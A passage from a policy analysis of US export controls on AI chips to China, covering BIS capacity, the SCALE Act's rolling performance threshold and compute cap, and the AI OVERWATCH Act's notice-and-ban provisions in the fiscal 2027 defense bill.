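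One answer is to make export controls harder to loosen than to tighten. The Entity List's voting rules already do this formally, but they did not stop BIS from suspending the Affiliates Rule, so a procedure inside the executive branch may not hold if the president wants a trade deal. Only Congress could bind BIS more firmly, but a statute that did so could also block sensible relaxations.

This argument for stability has the clearest supporting evidence. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the administration relaxed or suspended controls on the H20, the H200 and affiliates of listed companies, each within months of tightening or reaffirming them.

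### Whether BIS could handle more updates

Updating rules more often would mean more work for the Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes regulations and decides license applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a 52% increase after inflation. Almost none of the new positions went to the Export Administration, which had 217 in 2013 and 218 in 2024. BIS used the money mainly for enforcement and for a new office that keeps risky foreign technology out of American supply chains.

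The workload grew much faster. BIS handled about 20,000 license applications in 2012 and more than 40,000 in 2023, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Applications per Export Administration position rose from about 92 to more than 180. The report also found that funding for core export controls had stayed flat since 2010 after adjusting for inflation. This funding finding looks bleaker than GAO's figure largely because it excludes the supply chain office.

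| Measure | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $191 million (2024) | $235 million (2026) |
| License applications processed | nearly 38,000 (fiscal 2023) | about 30,500 (2025) |
| Average processing time | 38 days (fiscal 2023) | 62 days (2025) |
| Additions to the Entity List | 465 (2023) | 142 (2025) |

Staff losses have made things worse. BIS had 101 fewer employees by April 2026 than in 2024, a 19% drop. Transport Topics reported that nearly a fifth of the Export Administration's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to add 100 people by July.

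Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that the cuts reduce BIS's ability to write and revise rules and to anticipate their side effects. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because a short-staffed bureau will take longer to notice the next chip like the H20 and is more likely to publish a rule it has to correct six weeks later.

Warren and the chip industry blame the current leadership for slow licensing, but by BIS's own figures the average time was already 60 days in 2024, so nearly all of the increase since 2023 came before Kessler took over. BIS also points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in 2025.

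But the official average probably understates the backlog, because it leaves out applications that BIS has not yet processed. In Zheng's survey, 31% of companies had licenses pending for one to two years. More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey reported average reviews of over 180 days, twice the legal benchmark. The median was 210 days for companies exporting to China and 135 days for the others, though the second group had only seven companies.

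Kessler's control over licensing may cause part of the delay. Several people told Bloomberg that he insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, at a bureau that handles more than 100 a day. A person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and a White House spokesman praised its "nimble and hands-on approach." Former Commerce officials used the words "chaos" and "micromanaging" in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). If the critics are right, new licensing officers would not speed up licensing much until Kessler let them decide routine cases.

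BIS also lacks some basic tools. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the bureau's core computer systems date from 2006 and have had only patchwork repairs. It also cited a former official's account that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during that official's tenure. GAO found that the departments of Defense, Energy and State could not readily see all the information relevant to the applications they review. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and nobody there could confirm whether the bureau had used it after 2017. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to make a new one.

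The administration has asked Congress for a large increase in the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget, to $450 million and 1,077 positions in fiscal 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the appropriations committees to approve the increase, but they may not. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $303 million, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and got $235 million.

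Very little of the new budget request would help BIS revise its rules. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked House members for 370 more enforcement positions and for 38 engineers and technical experts in the Export Administration. Even those 38 would mainly support enforcement cases. The law firm Sheppard Mullin describes the increase as going almost entirely to enforcement. The number of enforcement officials posted overseas would rise from 25 to 65. More agents would help catch smugglers, but they would not shorten the queue for licenses or work out a better threshold.

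BIS could probably review its chip thresholds twice a year with its present staff. A small team can recalculate a threshold, and a new number affects few products. BIS expected only about 100 extra license applications a year from its H200 policy. It would struggle to revise its rules on destinations and ownership that often, and those rules failed in the Megaspeed case. Adding countries creates much more work, because every sizable chip order for a data center there may need a license, and officials have to check who owns the buyer.

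The White House can also get around a shortage of rule writers in BIS by having others write the rules, as it did in November 2026 with the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. But BIS still has to process the applications, including those from data centers that need a license by mid-February 2027. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) found the bureau relatively inactive for most of the 18 months to June 2026, so the November rule is the first large test of its current capacity.

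### What the evidence cannot settle

Solid evidence shows that chips improve fast, companies design products to fit under fixed limits, and BIS is short of licensing staff. The evidence that exporters lose sales is weaker but credible. Most of the disagreement over frequent updates is about how to weigh the damage from waiting against the damage from acting too soon, which is a matter of judgment.

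Suppose officials suspect that a new product or route is giving China computing power that matters. Let *p* be the chance that they are right, *D* the harm from waiting if they are, and *E* the harm from a needless restriction if they are wrong. Acting now is better when:

p × D > (1 − p) × E

If the two harms are equal, officials should wait until they are more than 50% sure. The threshold falls to 20% if delay is four times as harmful as error, and rises to 80% if error is four times as harmful as delay.

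Moolenaar and Warren in effect think *D* is large, because chips that reach China stay there and could help its military. Huang and the trade associations think *E* is large, because a Chinese customer who learns to use Huawei's chips and software may never come back. Both could be right. We would need better information on what Chinese developers do with additional chips to estimate *D*, and a record of whether buyers return when sales resume to estimate *E*. Sales of the H200 could have provided that record, but China limited purchases and Nvidia stopped selling the chip there in November 2026.

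## Writing a limit that moves with the technology

BIS can revise a chip limit at any time, but it has no duty to do so. A rule could set a date for review, or replace the fixed number with a formula that updates the limit as chips improve. The table compares five such designs, which differ most in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Design | Who sets the value | Data needed | How often it changes | If nobody acts |
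|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number with a scheduled review | BIS, or Congress at first and BIS later | Chip specifications, sales, evidence of evasion | On the review dates | The old number stays |
| Share of the best American chip's performance | BIS, by formula | American datasheets | With each new American chip | The limit rises as American chips improve |
| Margin above the best chip China makes at scale | BIS, using an intelligence assessment | Performance and output of Chinese chips | Every year | The last limit stays and gets stricter relative to Chinese chips |
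| Cap on total computing power | BIS | Chinese output, imports and the American total | Every year or with each license | Sales continue until they reach the last cap |
| Limit that expires | Congress or BIS | Whatever they consider at renewal | At each expiry | The limit disappears |

### Review dates, formulas and expiry

The ceilings in the January 2026 rule are fixed numbers with no review date. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes the rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint," because the administration can change it at any time and can approve chips above the ceilings.

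The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would make the technical limits harder to change. The Senate version puts them in the statute, and the head of BIS could change them only once 24 months have passed since Congress received a strategy on AI. In the House version the wait is 18 months, and a policy committee would have to approve changes by majority vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Both versions allow revisions but don't require them.

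BIS has already written one limit that changes without a new decision. The transistor count is due to rise in 2027 and again in 2029, but BIS had to guess in 2025 how fast transistor counts in ordinary chips would grow.

A limit based on American chips is the easiest to calculate, since BIS needs only datasheets. But it rises with Nvidia's progress even if China makes none. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950, the 2026 flagship of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. It expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If the rule allowed half the performance of the best American chip, China could buy chips 3.4 times as fast as Huawei's best in 2026 and almost nine times as fast in 2027.

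The January rule also caps volume at half of American shipments. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that the rule could permit up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make itself that year. The cap applies to each product separately and does not depend on how much computing power China already has.

An expiry date forces a decision, but it also determines what happens if no one acts. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales. The ban would lapse unless Congress extended it, so delay would favor sales. Officials who want delay to favor restrictions can put the expiry date on a relaxation instead. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule works this way, because the restrictions return in January 2027 if BIS does nothing.

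### Moolenaar's proposal

In a July 2025 letter objecting to H20 sales, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, outlined a floating benchmark. He gave the details in a second letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 25, posted on the committee's website, and called the proposal a rolling technical threshold.

Under the August proposal, American companies could sell China chips that are at most "a marginal improvement over the most advanced chip China can produce domestically." A Chinese chip would count only if factories made it at "a commercially relevant scale." BIS would set limits on total processing performance (TPP), performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. It would base them on a yearly assessment that the intelligence agencies make with at least medium confidence.

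Moolenaar added a limit on quantity to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips." China's own production and the chips sold to it could together provide "no more than 10% of the United States' aggregate" computing power. BIS could refuse a license for a chip under the performance limit if the sale would take China over the cap. American cloud companies could rent Chinese customers chips up to the same performance limit, but would have to keep out military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model.

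He wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware without giving them enough of it to catch up. He thought selling them chips even moderately better than Huawei's would help them compete with American AI companies.

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The bill is stricter than the letter and gives numbers where the letter was vague.

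| Term | Letter of August 2025 | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over the best Chinese chip | "Marginal improvement" | At most 10% |
| Scale at which a Chinese chip counts | "Commercially relevant" | Enough to meet 25% of yearly demand in China and other countries of concern |
| Measures | TPP, performance density, interconnect speed, memory bandwidth | At least processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory |
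| If no Chinese chip counts | Not addressed | Deny all applications |
| Cap on total computing power | 10% of the American total | 5% of the American total |

Commerce and the director of national intelligence would have 180 days to publish the measures. Commerce would have a year to set the first limit and would then update it at least once a year. It could lower the limit only if it told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. Chips below the limit would still face existing controls such as the Entity List, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026).

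The bill has some drafting problems. It covers chips classified under 3A090 and related entries. The H20, whose sales prompted the original proposal, falls below those thresholds, so Commerce would have to designate it separately. The bill also lets either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee block the removal of a measure by objecting in writing. The Supreme Court struck down a similar one-chamber veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so a court would probably not enforce this one. The bill has no fallback if Commerce misses a yearly update.

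AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for Moolenaar's bill and no action after its introduction.

### Testing the H20 and H200

An example shows how the limit would work. It assumes that:

- the margin is 10%, as in the SCALE Act;
- the reference chip is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026 and of which Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 in 2026;
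- an American chip has to stay within every limit.

According to Epoch AI, the 950PR performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2,000 × 4, or 8,000, so the TPP limit is 8,000 × 1.1, or 8,800. Its two logic dies have a combined area of about 800 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 10 and a limit of 11. Its memory bandwidth is 1,600 gigabytes per second, which gives a limit of 1,760 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed makes no difference, because Huawei advertises faster links for the Ascend 950 than either Nvidia chip has.

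Suppose that a year later Huawei replaces the 950PR with the Ascend 960, which Epoch AI lists for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the planned chip 9,600 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 16,000. Huawei will make the 960 with the same manufacturing process as the 950, so the example assumes that it doubles the speed by doubling the amount of silicon, which leaves the density at 10.

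| | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in 2026 (Ascend 950PR) | 8,800 | 11 | 1,760 |
| Limit in 2027 (Ascend 960) | 17,600 | 11 | 10,560 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

In 2026 the H200 exceeds all three limits. The H20 has only about a quarter of the permitted TPP, but its memory is more than twice as fast as the limit allows, so China could not buy it either.

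That result depends on which version of the Ascend 950 is the reference. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, uses the same logic dies with memory that runs at 4,000 gigabytes per second. Using it as the reference would raise the memory limit to 4,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 would pass. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 units of the 950DT this year, but Moolenaar's letter leaves unclear whether that is a commercially relevant scale.

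In 2027 the H20 is within every limit. The H200 is within the limits for TPP and memory but still exceeds the one for density, because Nvidia's manufacturer packs much more computing power into each square millimeter. The SCALE Act does not require Commerce to measure density, and without that limit the H200 would become eligible for sale as soon as Huawei made the 960 at scale. Huawei may reach that point later than it plans, since a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives cites projections that China will not match the H200's processing power until 2028.

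The bill's 25% test could override all of this. Suppose demand in 2026 equals Huawei's estimated output of 1.5 million chips plus the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had licensed for China by May. The 950PR would supply 32% of the chips and would qualify. But it would supply only about 22% of the computing power, because each one is about half as fast as an H200. On that measure, Commerce would have to deny every application. The bill does not specify whether to count chips or computing power. Commerce could avoid such an abrupt change by basing the limit on several Chinese chips, weighted by output, but the bill refers only to the most capable one.

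### What a 10% cap would allow

The cap needs an estimate of American computing power, which no agency publishes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 and Huawei the equivalent of 880,000. In a December 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%. If 75% of Nvidia's 2026 output stays in the United States:

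American total = 0.75 × 23 million = 17.25 million H100s

Cap for China = 0.10 × 17.25 million = 1.725 million

Room for American sales = 1.725 million − 0.88 million = 845,000

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so Moolenaar's cap would have let China buy about 845,000 H200s, slightly fewer than BIS licensed in the six months to May 2026. Only his performance limit would have stopped those sales.

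The estimate is rough. It leaves out chips designed by Google, Amazon and other American companies, which would raise the cap, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, which would use up some of it. The 75% comes from a survey of large computing clusters and may not match the share of new chips.

With the SCALE Act's 5%, the cap would be 862,500. Huawei's own output already exceeds that, so Commerce would presume denial for every sale.

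Counting installed chips instead of one year's production makes the cap tighter still. If China has the 2.7 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated, a 10% cap would allow no sales until the United States had at least 27 million. A 5% cap would allow none until it had at least 54 million, which is more than twice what Nvidia will produce for the whole world in 2026. The letter adds up production and sales without specifying a period, but the bill clearly counts installed chips and those Chinese companies use remotely.

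Smuggled chips belong in the total too, but they are hard to count. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. If the cap counted only legal sales, China's total could far exceed it without BIS refusing any licenses.

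### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Chinese production vary enough to decide whether the cap allows any sales. The table applies several of them to the example above.

| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese output (H100 equivalents) | Room for American sales |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the Institute for Progress | 250,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 400,000 | 1,325,000 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | 880,000 | 845,000 |
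| Upper end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei only | about 1.4 million | about 345,000 |
| Three million Ascend 910Cs | about 2.4 million | None |

The last row shows one reading of an estimate that reportedly influenced the decision to allow H200 sales. In his December letter, Moolenaar quoted a Bloomberg report that officials had considered forecasts of Huawei making "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. He doubted that China could make the chip at scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910Cs, mostly with stockpiled memory, and 1.5 million Ascend chips in total.

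The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Commerce estimated in mid-2025 that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips that year, and Moolenaar's August letter describes this as domestic manufacturing. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for the same year includes chips with foreign parts, so both figures could be roughly right.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is the most convincing in the table because it is based on the supply of memory, the part Huawei has most trouble getting, and is close to a figure reported by the Wall Street Journal. But Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory speculative.

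Congress could ask for better data without adopting a formula. The Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require an official assessment of Chinese AI chips, including their processing power, memory, interconnect bandwidth, manufacturing cost and yield (the share of chips that work). *Report on Artificial Intelligence Power of China*, a proposed House amendment to the defense bill, calls for a first report within 180 days and another each year for three years.

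Political pressure would remain even with more data, because officials who wanted more sales would have a reason to favor high estimates of Chinese performance if the intelligence assessment set the limit. The SCALE Act addresses this by requiring Commerce to publish the measures and report its findings to four congressional committees, whose members could question an estimate that suddenly doubled.

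### Chips designed in China and made elsewhere

The 910C shows why the place of manufacture matters. Moolenaar's December letter cites the analysis firm TechInsights, which took the chip apart and found the logic dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a front company, along with South Korean memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If BIS used the 910C as the reference, the TPP limit would be about 13,700 instead of 8,800, so Huawei would have loosened one export control by evading another.

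The SCALE Act deals with this by counting only chips designed by a company from a country of concern and made in China. This rule works for the 910C, but it is less clear how it applies to a chip with Chinese logic and smuggled Korean memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 80,000 such chips in 2026. BIS could require every major component to come from China, but it would then have to trace the memory in each version of a chip.

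For the cap, however, BIS should count the 910C toward China's total, because a die from Taiwan computes just as fast as one from Shanghai. The letter's formula, which adds domestic production to chips sold into China, might leave out a chip that Huawei assembled from illegally obtained parts. The bill avoids this by counting all AI hardware installed in China, whoever made it.

### What the measurements leave out

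The choice of measure affects the cap as well as the limit on each chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028, if Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's by processing power but 3.2% by total memory bandwidth. The SCALE Act applies its cap to each measure separately, so the most restrictive measure would determine how much could be exported.

TPP also uses a chip's best score across all bit lengths. Huawei can therefore raise a chip's TPP by improving 4-bit operations, which are mainly useful for running finished models, without making it much faster at training. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's updated plans emphasize such low-precision formats. BIS could prevent the limit from rising too far by comparing chips separately at 4, 8 and 16 bits.

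Networking is harder to handle because it is a property of the whole system. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips, and White House officials reportedly found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. Moolenaar replied that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do it. That is a fair point about how much total computing power China can produce, since Ascend chips are scarce. But a developer that already has the chips can link them to do more than their individual specifications suggest.

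Software probably makes Huawei's chips less useful in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. An American chip with the same specifications would therefore probably be more useful to a Chinese developer, and a limit based on specifications would not account for the difference. BIS could test Huawei's and American chips on real AI tasks, but the results would depend on the tasks it chose, and companies would find them harder to predict than specifications.

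### Exaggeration and secrecy

Huawei already has commercial reasons to exaggerate, and it would gain another because reporting better performance would raise the limit for its Chinese customers. Its chairman, Eric Xu, claimed in September 2026 that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That may well be true, given how few H200s had arrived, but an intelligence assessment could not accept such a claim without checking it.

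China also has reasons to hide progress, such as avoiding tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor, well beyond what US controls were meant to allow. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the release as part of a pattern of Americans underestimating Chinese progress.

The cap partly offsets the incentive to exaggerate. To raise the performance limit, Huawei would have to convince analysts that it was making a better chip in large numbers, and the chips they counted would use up China's allowance. Hiding output would leave more room under the cap but could keep the new chip from counting as a reference for the limit.

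Performance is also fairly easy to check, because an agency can buy an Ascend chip and test it. Production is harder to verify, because analysts have to infer it from indirect evidence such as memory supplies and factory equipment, and a company could stockpile a new chip in secret.

### Raising the limit as China improves

Each advance in Chinese chips would allow the US to export better ones. Huawei earlier planned to double performance with each of its next two generations of chips, which would raise the TPP limit to about 35,200 by the time Huawei was making the Ascend 970 at scale. That is well above the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 and just under the B200's 36,000. Somala and Bye report that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. If that refers to 4-bit speed, the limit would be about 61,600, and the B200 would easily meet the TPP limit.

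Moolenaar replies that the right comparison is with what Chinese buyers could get at home. That is persuasive for a single chip but not for a million, because the bill would treat the 970 as widely available once it met a quarter of demand, and American sales could then supply much of the rest. The limit on quantity therefore becomes more important as Chinese chips improve, and BIS should not adopt the performance formula without it.

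The SCALE Act would still let Commerce refuse such sales, and it does not direct the department to relax any existing control. But exporters would expect approval for chips under a published limit, and a future administration that wanted sales could cite the formula to justify them.

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that it would keep China dependent. Chinese officials limited purchases even of the H200, which has about twice the 950PR's processing power, so they are unlikely to welcome a chip that is only 10% better than the 950PR. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, partly for its software, so some would probably buy the chip if Beijing let them. The case for the limit does not depend on those sales, because the limit would restrict China's computing power even if Nvidia sold nothing.

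## Putting chip controls into law

Moolenaar's SCALE Act had no cosponsors, but three other chip bills are close to becoming law. The AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act are in the compromise text of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released that text on December 8, 2026.

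As of December 9, neither chamber had passed the final bill. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up that day, and both chambers were to vote afterward, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

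### What Congress can do itself

Congress has five main ways to take a decision on chips away from Commerce, or at least to limit the department's choices.

| Tool | Effect on chip sales | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a class of chips | Commerce must refuse every license | Only a new law or an expiry date ends it |
| Notice and waiting period | Commerce must tell committees before it approves a sale | Blocking the sale takes another law |
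| Order to issue a rule | Commerce must write a particular control | Commerce fills in the details and may be late |
| Condition on funding | BIS may not spend money on, for example, licensing a named chip | Usually lapses with the fiscal year |
| Disapproval of a rule | The rule loses its force, and BIS may not issue a similar one | The president can veto the disapproval |

Congress can disapprove a new rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives it a limited time to act and prevents senators from filibustering the resolution. Rejecting the January 2026 rule, for example, would have restored the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200. But a president rarely agrees to cancel a rule his own administration has just issued, so Congress has mostly used the act soon after a new president takes office. The act also excludes decisions about particular companies, so Congress could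 not use it against a single license, and probably not against an "is informed" letter.

The defense bill relies on the first three tools.

### Why blocking a sale can take two-thirds of Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act takes its notice and waiting period from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the president has to notify Congress of a major arms sale, usually 30 days before approving it, and Congress can vote to stop the sale.

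At first, Congress could block an arms sale with a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ended that with *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country. The law let either chamber overturn such a decision, and the House did so in 1975. The Court ruled that a vote changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers have to pass it and send it to the president. In 1986 Congress amended the arms-sales law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

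A president who wants a sale will normally veto a resolution against it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The president therefore needs only 34 senators to save the sale. Ronald Reagan had exactly 34 in 1986, when the Senate failed to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, but none has ever blocked a sale, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

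Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that Congress has most of its influence before it receives formal notice of an arms sale. The department tells the committees about the sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a committee's chair or ranking member objects, the department generally holds off and negotiates. These holds have no legal force, and the Trump administration bypassed one in February 2025 to move ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

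The AI OVERWATCH Act does not create an informal stage like this. Commerce could adopt one voluntarily, but an administration that dislikes the review has little reason to lengthen it.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and BIS controls chips only because Congress passed a law allowing it to. Some opponents object that putting chip controls into law intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs, but their argument is weak given Congress's role.

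### The path to the December text

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, the forerunner of these bills, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate included it in the previous year's defense bill, which passed 77–20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version lacked it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) argues that the act's core principles survived in the January 2026 rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

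Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The committee approved it 42–2 in January.

The defense bill itself met more resistance. The House passed its version by only 216–212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the Senate version because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. By mid-October, that version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

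Negotiators therefore wrote the compromise as a new bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covers intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Sponsors wanted their measures in it because few members will vote against the whole bill over chips. On December 3, shortly before questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed.

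### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

Mast offered a full text of the act in June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators later changed at least the length of the ban, so other details may differ in the final bill. The June text divides data center chips into two groups.

It allows sales of "covered" chips after notice to Congress. A chip is covered if BIS classifies it under 3A090 or a related entry, or if it meets any of these thresholds:

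- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 for the two.

It bans sales of "restricted" chips, which are covered chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. A covered chip that first went on the market after January 1, 2026 is also restricted if it meets any of the first three thresholds above.

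The table applies these definitions to chips sold to China.

| Chip | TPP | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Notice and review | Memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Notice and review | TPP under 21,000 and density of 19.4 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | Notice and review | TPP just under 21,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Ban | TPP over 21,000 |
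| New chip with the H200's specifications | 15,832 | Ban | Launch after January 1, 2026 |
| New chip with the H20's specifications | 2,368 | Notice and review | Too slow for the ban, but with fast memory |

Khawam writes that the launch date prevents companies from designing future chips to get around the rules. That is true of a chip like the H800, which kept the full computing speed of the H100. But the ban on new chips does not take memory bandwidth into account, so Nvidia could launch another chip like the H20 and still apply for licenses. Congress could close this gap by adding the memory thresholds to the definition of a restricted chip.

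The June text also exempts chips that companies neither design nor market for data centers, however fast they are. BIS's rules cover such chips if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and the text does not stop BIS from continuing to require licenses for them.

The license requirement depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, regardless of where the chips are going. Putting this rule in a statute would prevent a repeat of the confusion in 2025 and 2026 over whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses.

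### What Commerce would have to tell Congress

At least 30 days before approving a license for covered chips, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The wait would be 60 days if BIS sends them between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. BIS could not avoid this requirement by issuing a general license that covers many sales at once.

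BIS would also have to certify that:

- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities, even indirectly;
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips or parts such as high-bandwidth memory for American buyers;
- the sale will not harm the American lead in total computing power;
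- the sale will not harm national security.

The first certification would be hard to make honestly about a large Chinese technology company. The Defense Department lists Tencent, for example, as a Chinese military company. Read literally, the requirement would also nearly ban selling H200s to anyone who might publish a model that the Chinese military could download.

But courts would have little power to enforce it, because the new section would become part of ECRA and share its exemption from ordinary court review. Congress would be the main check on a dubious certificate. The ban on restricted chips is different because it is a specific, mandatory prohibition of the kind that earlier challengers to BIS could not point to. Someone harmed by a sale would still have to show that they had the right to sue.

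Congress would have little time to block a sale. It would have to enact the resolution within the 30 days, and the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. The president could therefore use 11 or 12 of the 30 days, leaving fewer than 20 for both chambers to pass the resolution and override a veto.

Mast's original bill, H.R. 6875, made it easier to get a vote by giving resolutions a fast-track procedure in the Senate and priority in the House. The June text has neither. Supporters with the 67 senators needed to override a veto could also end a filibuster, which takes 60, but Senate leaders might never schedule the vote. Restoring the fast track would let members force their colleagues to take a public position on a sale, even if they could not stop it.

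The notices would be useful even without a vote. If BIS proposed to approve all of the roughly 100 applications a year it expected under the January rule, about eight would be before Congress at any time. The committees could ask about a buyer before the chips shipped, instead of requesting license files months later, as they did with Huawei.

### How the ban changed

The original bill froze licenses for all covered chips, but only until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy. It had no separate ban on the fastest (Blackwell-class) chips, but the House committee had added one by January 2026.

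The June text keeps both. Its ban has no expiry date, but BIS could change the technical limits 24 months after delivering what the bill now calls an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that never wrote it would be unable to approve H200 exports.

The Senate version limited the ban to 18 months, down from two years, according to a July news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). The December text keeps the shorter period. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

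If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban will end in June 2028, about seven months before his term does. Sales would not restart automatically, because BIS already presumes it will deny license applications for chips this fast. But Commerce would again decide whether to allow sales while Trump was still in office.

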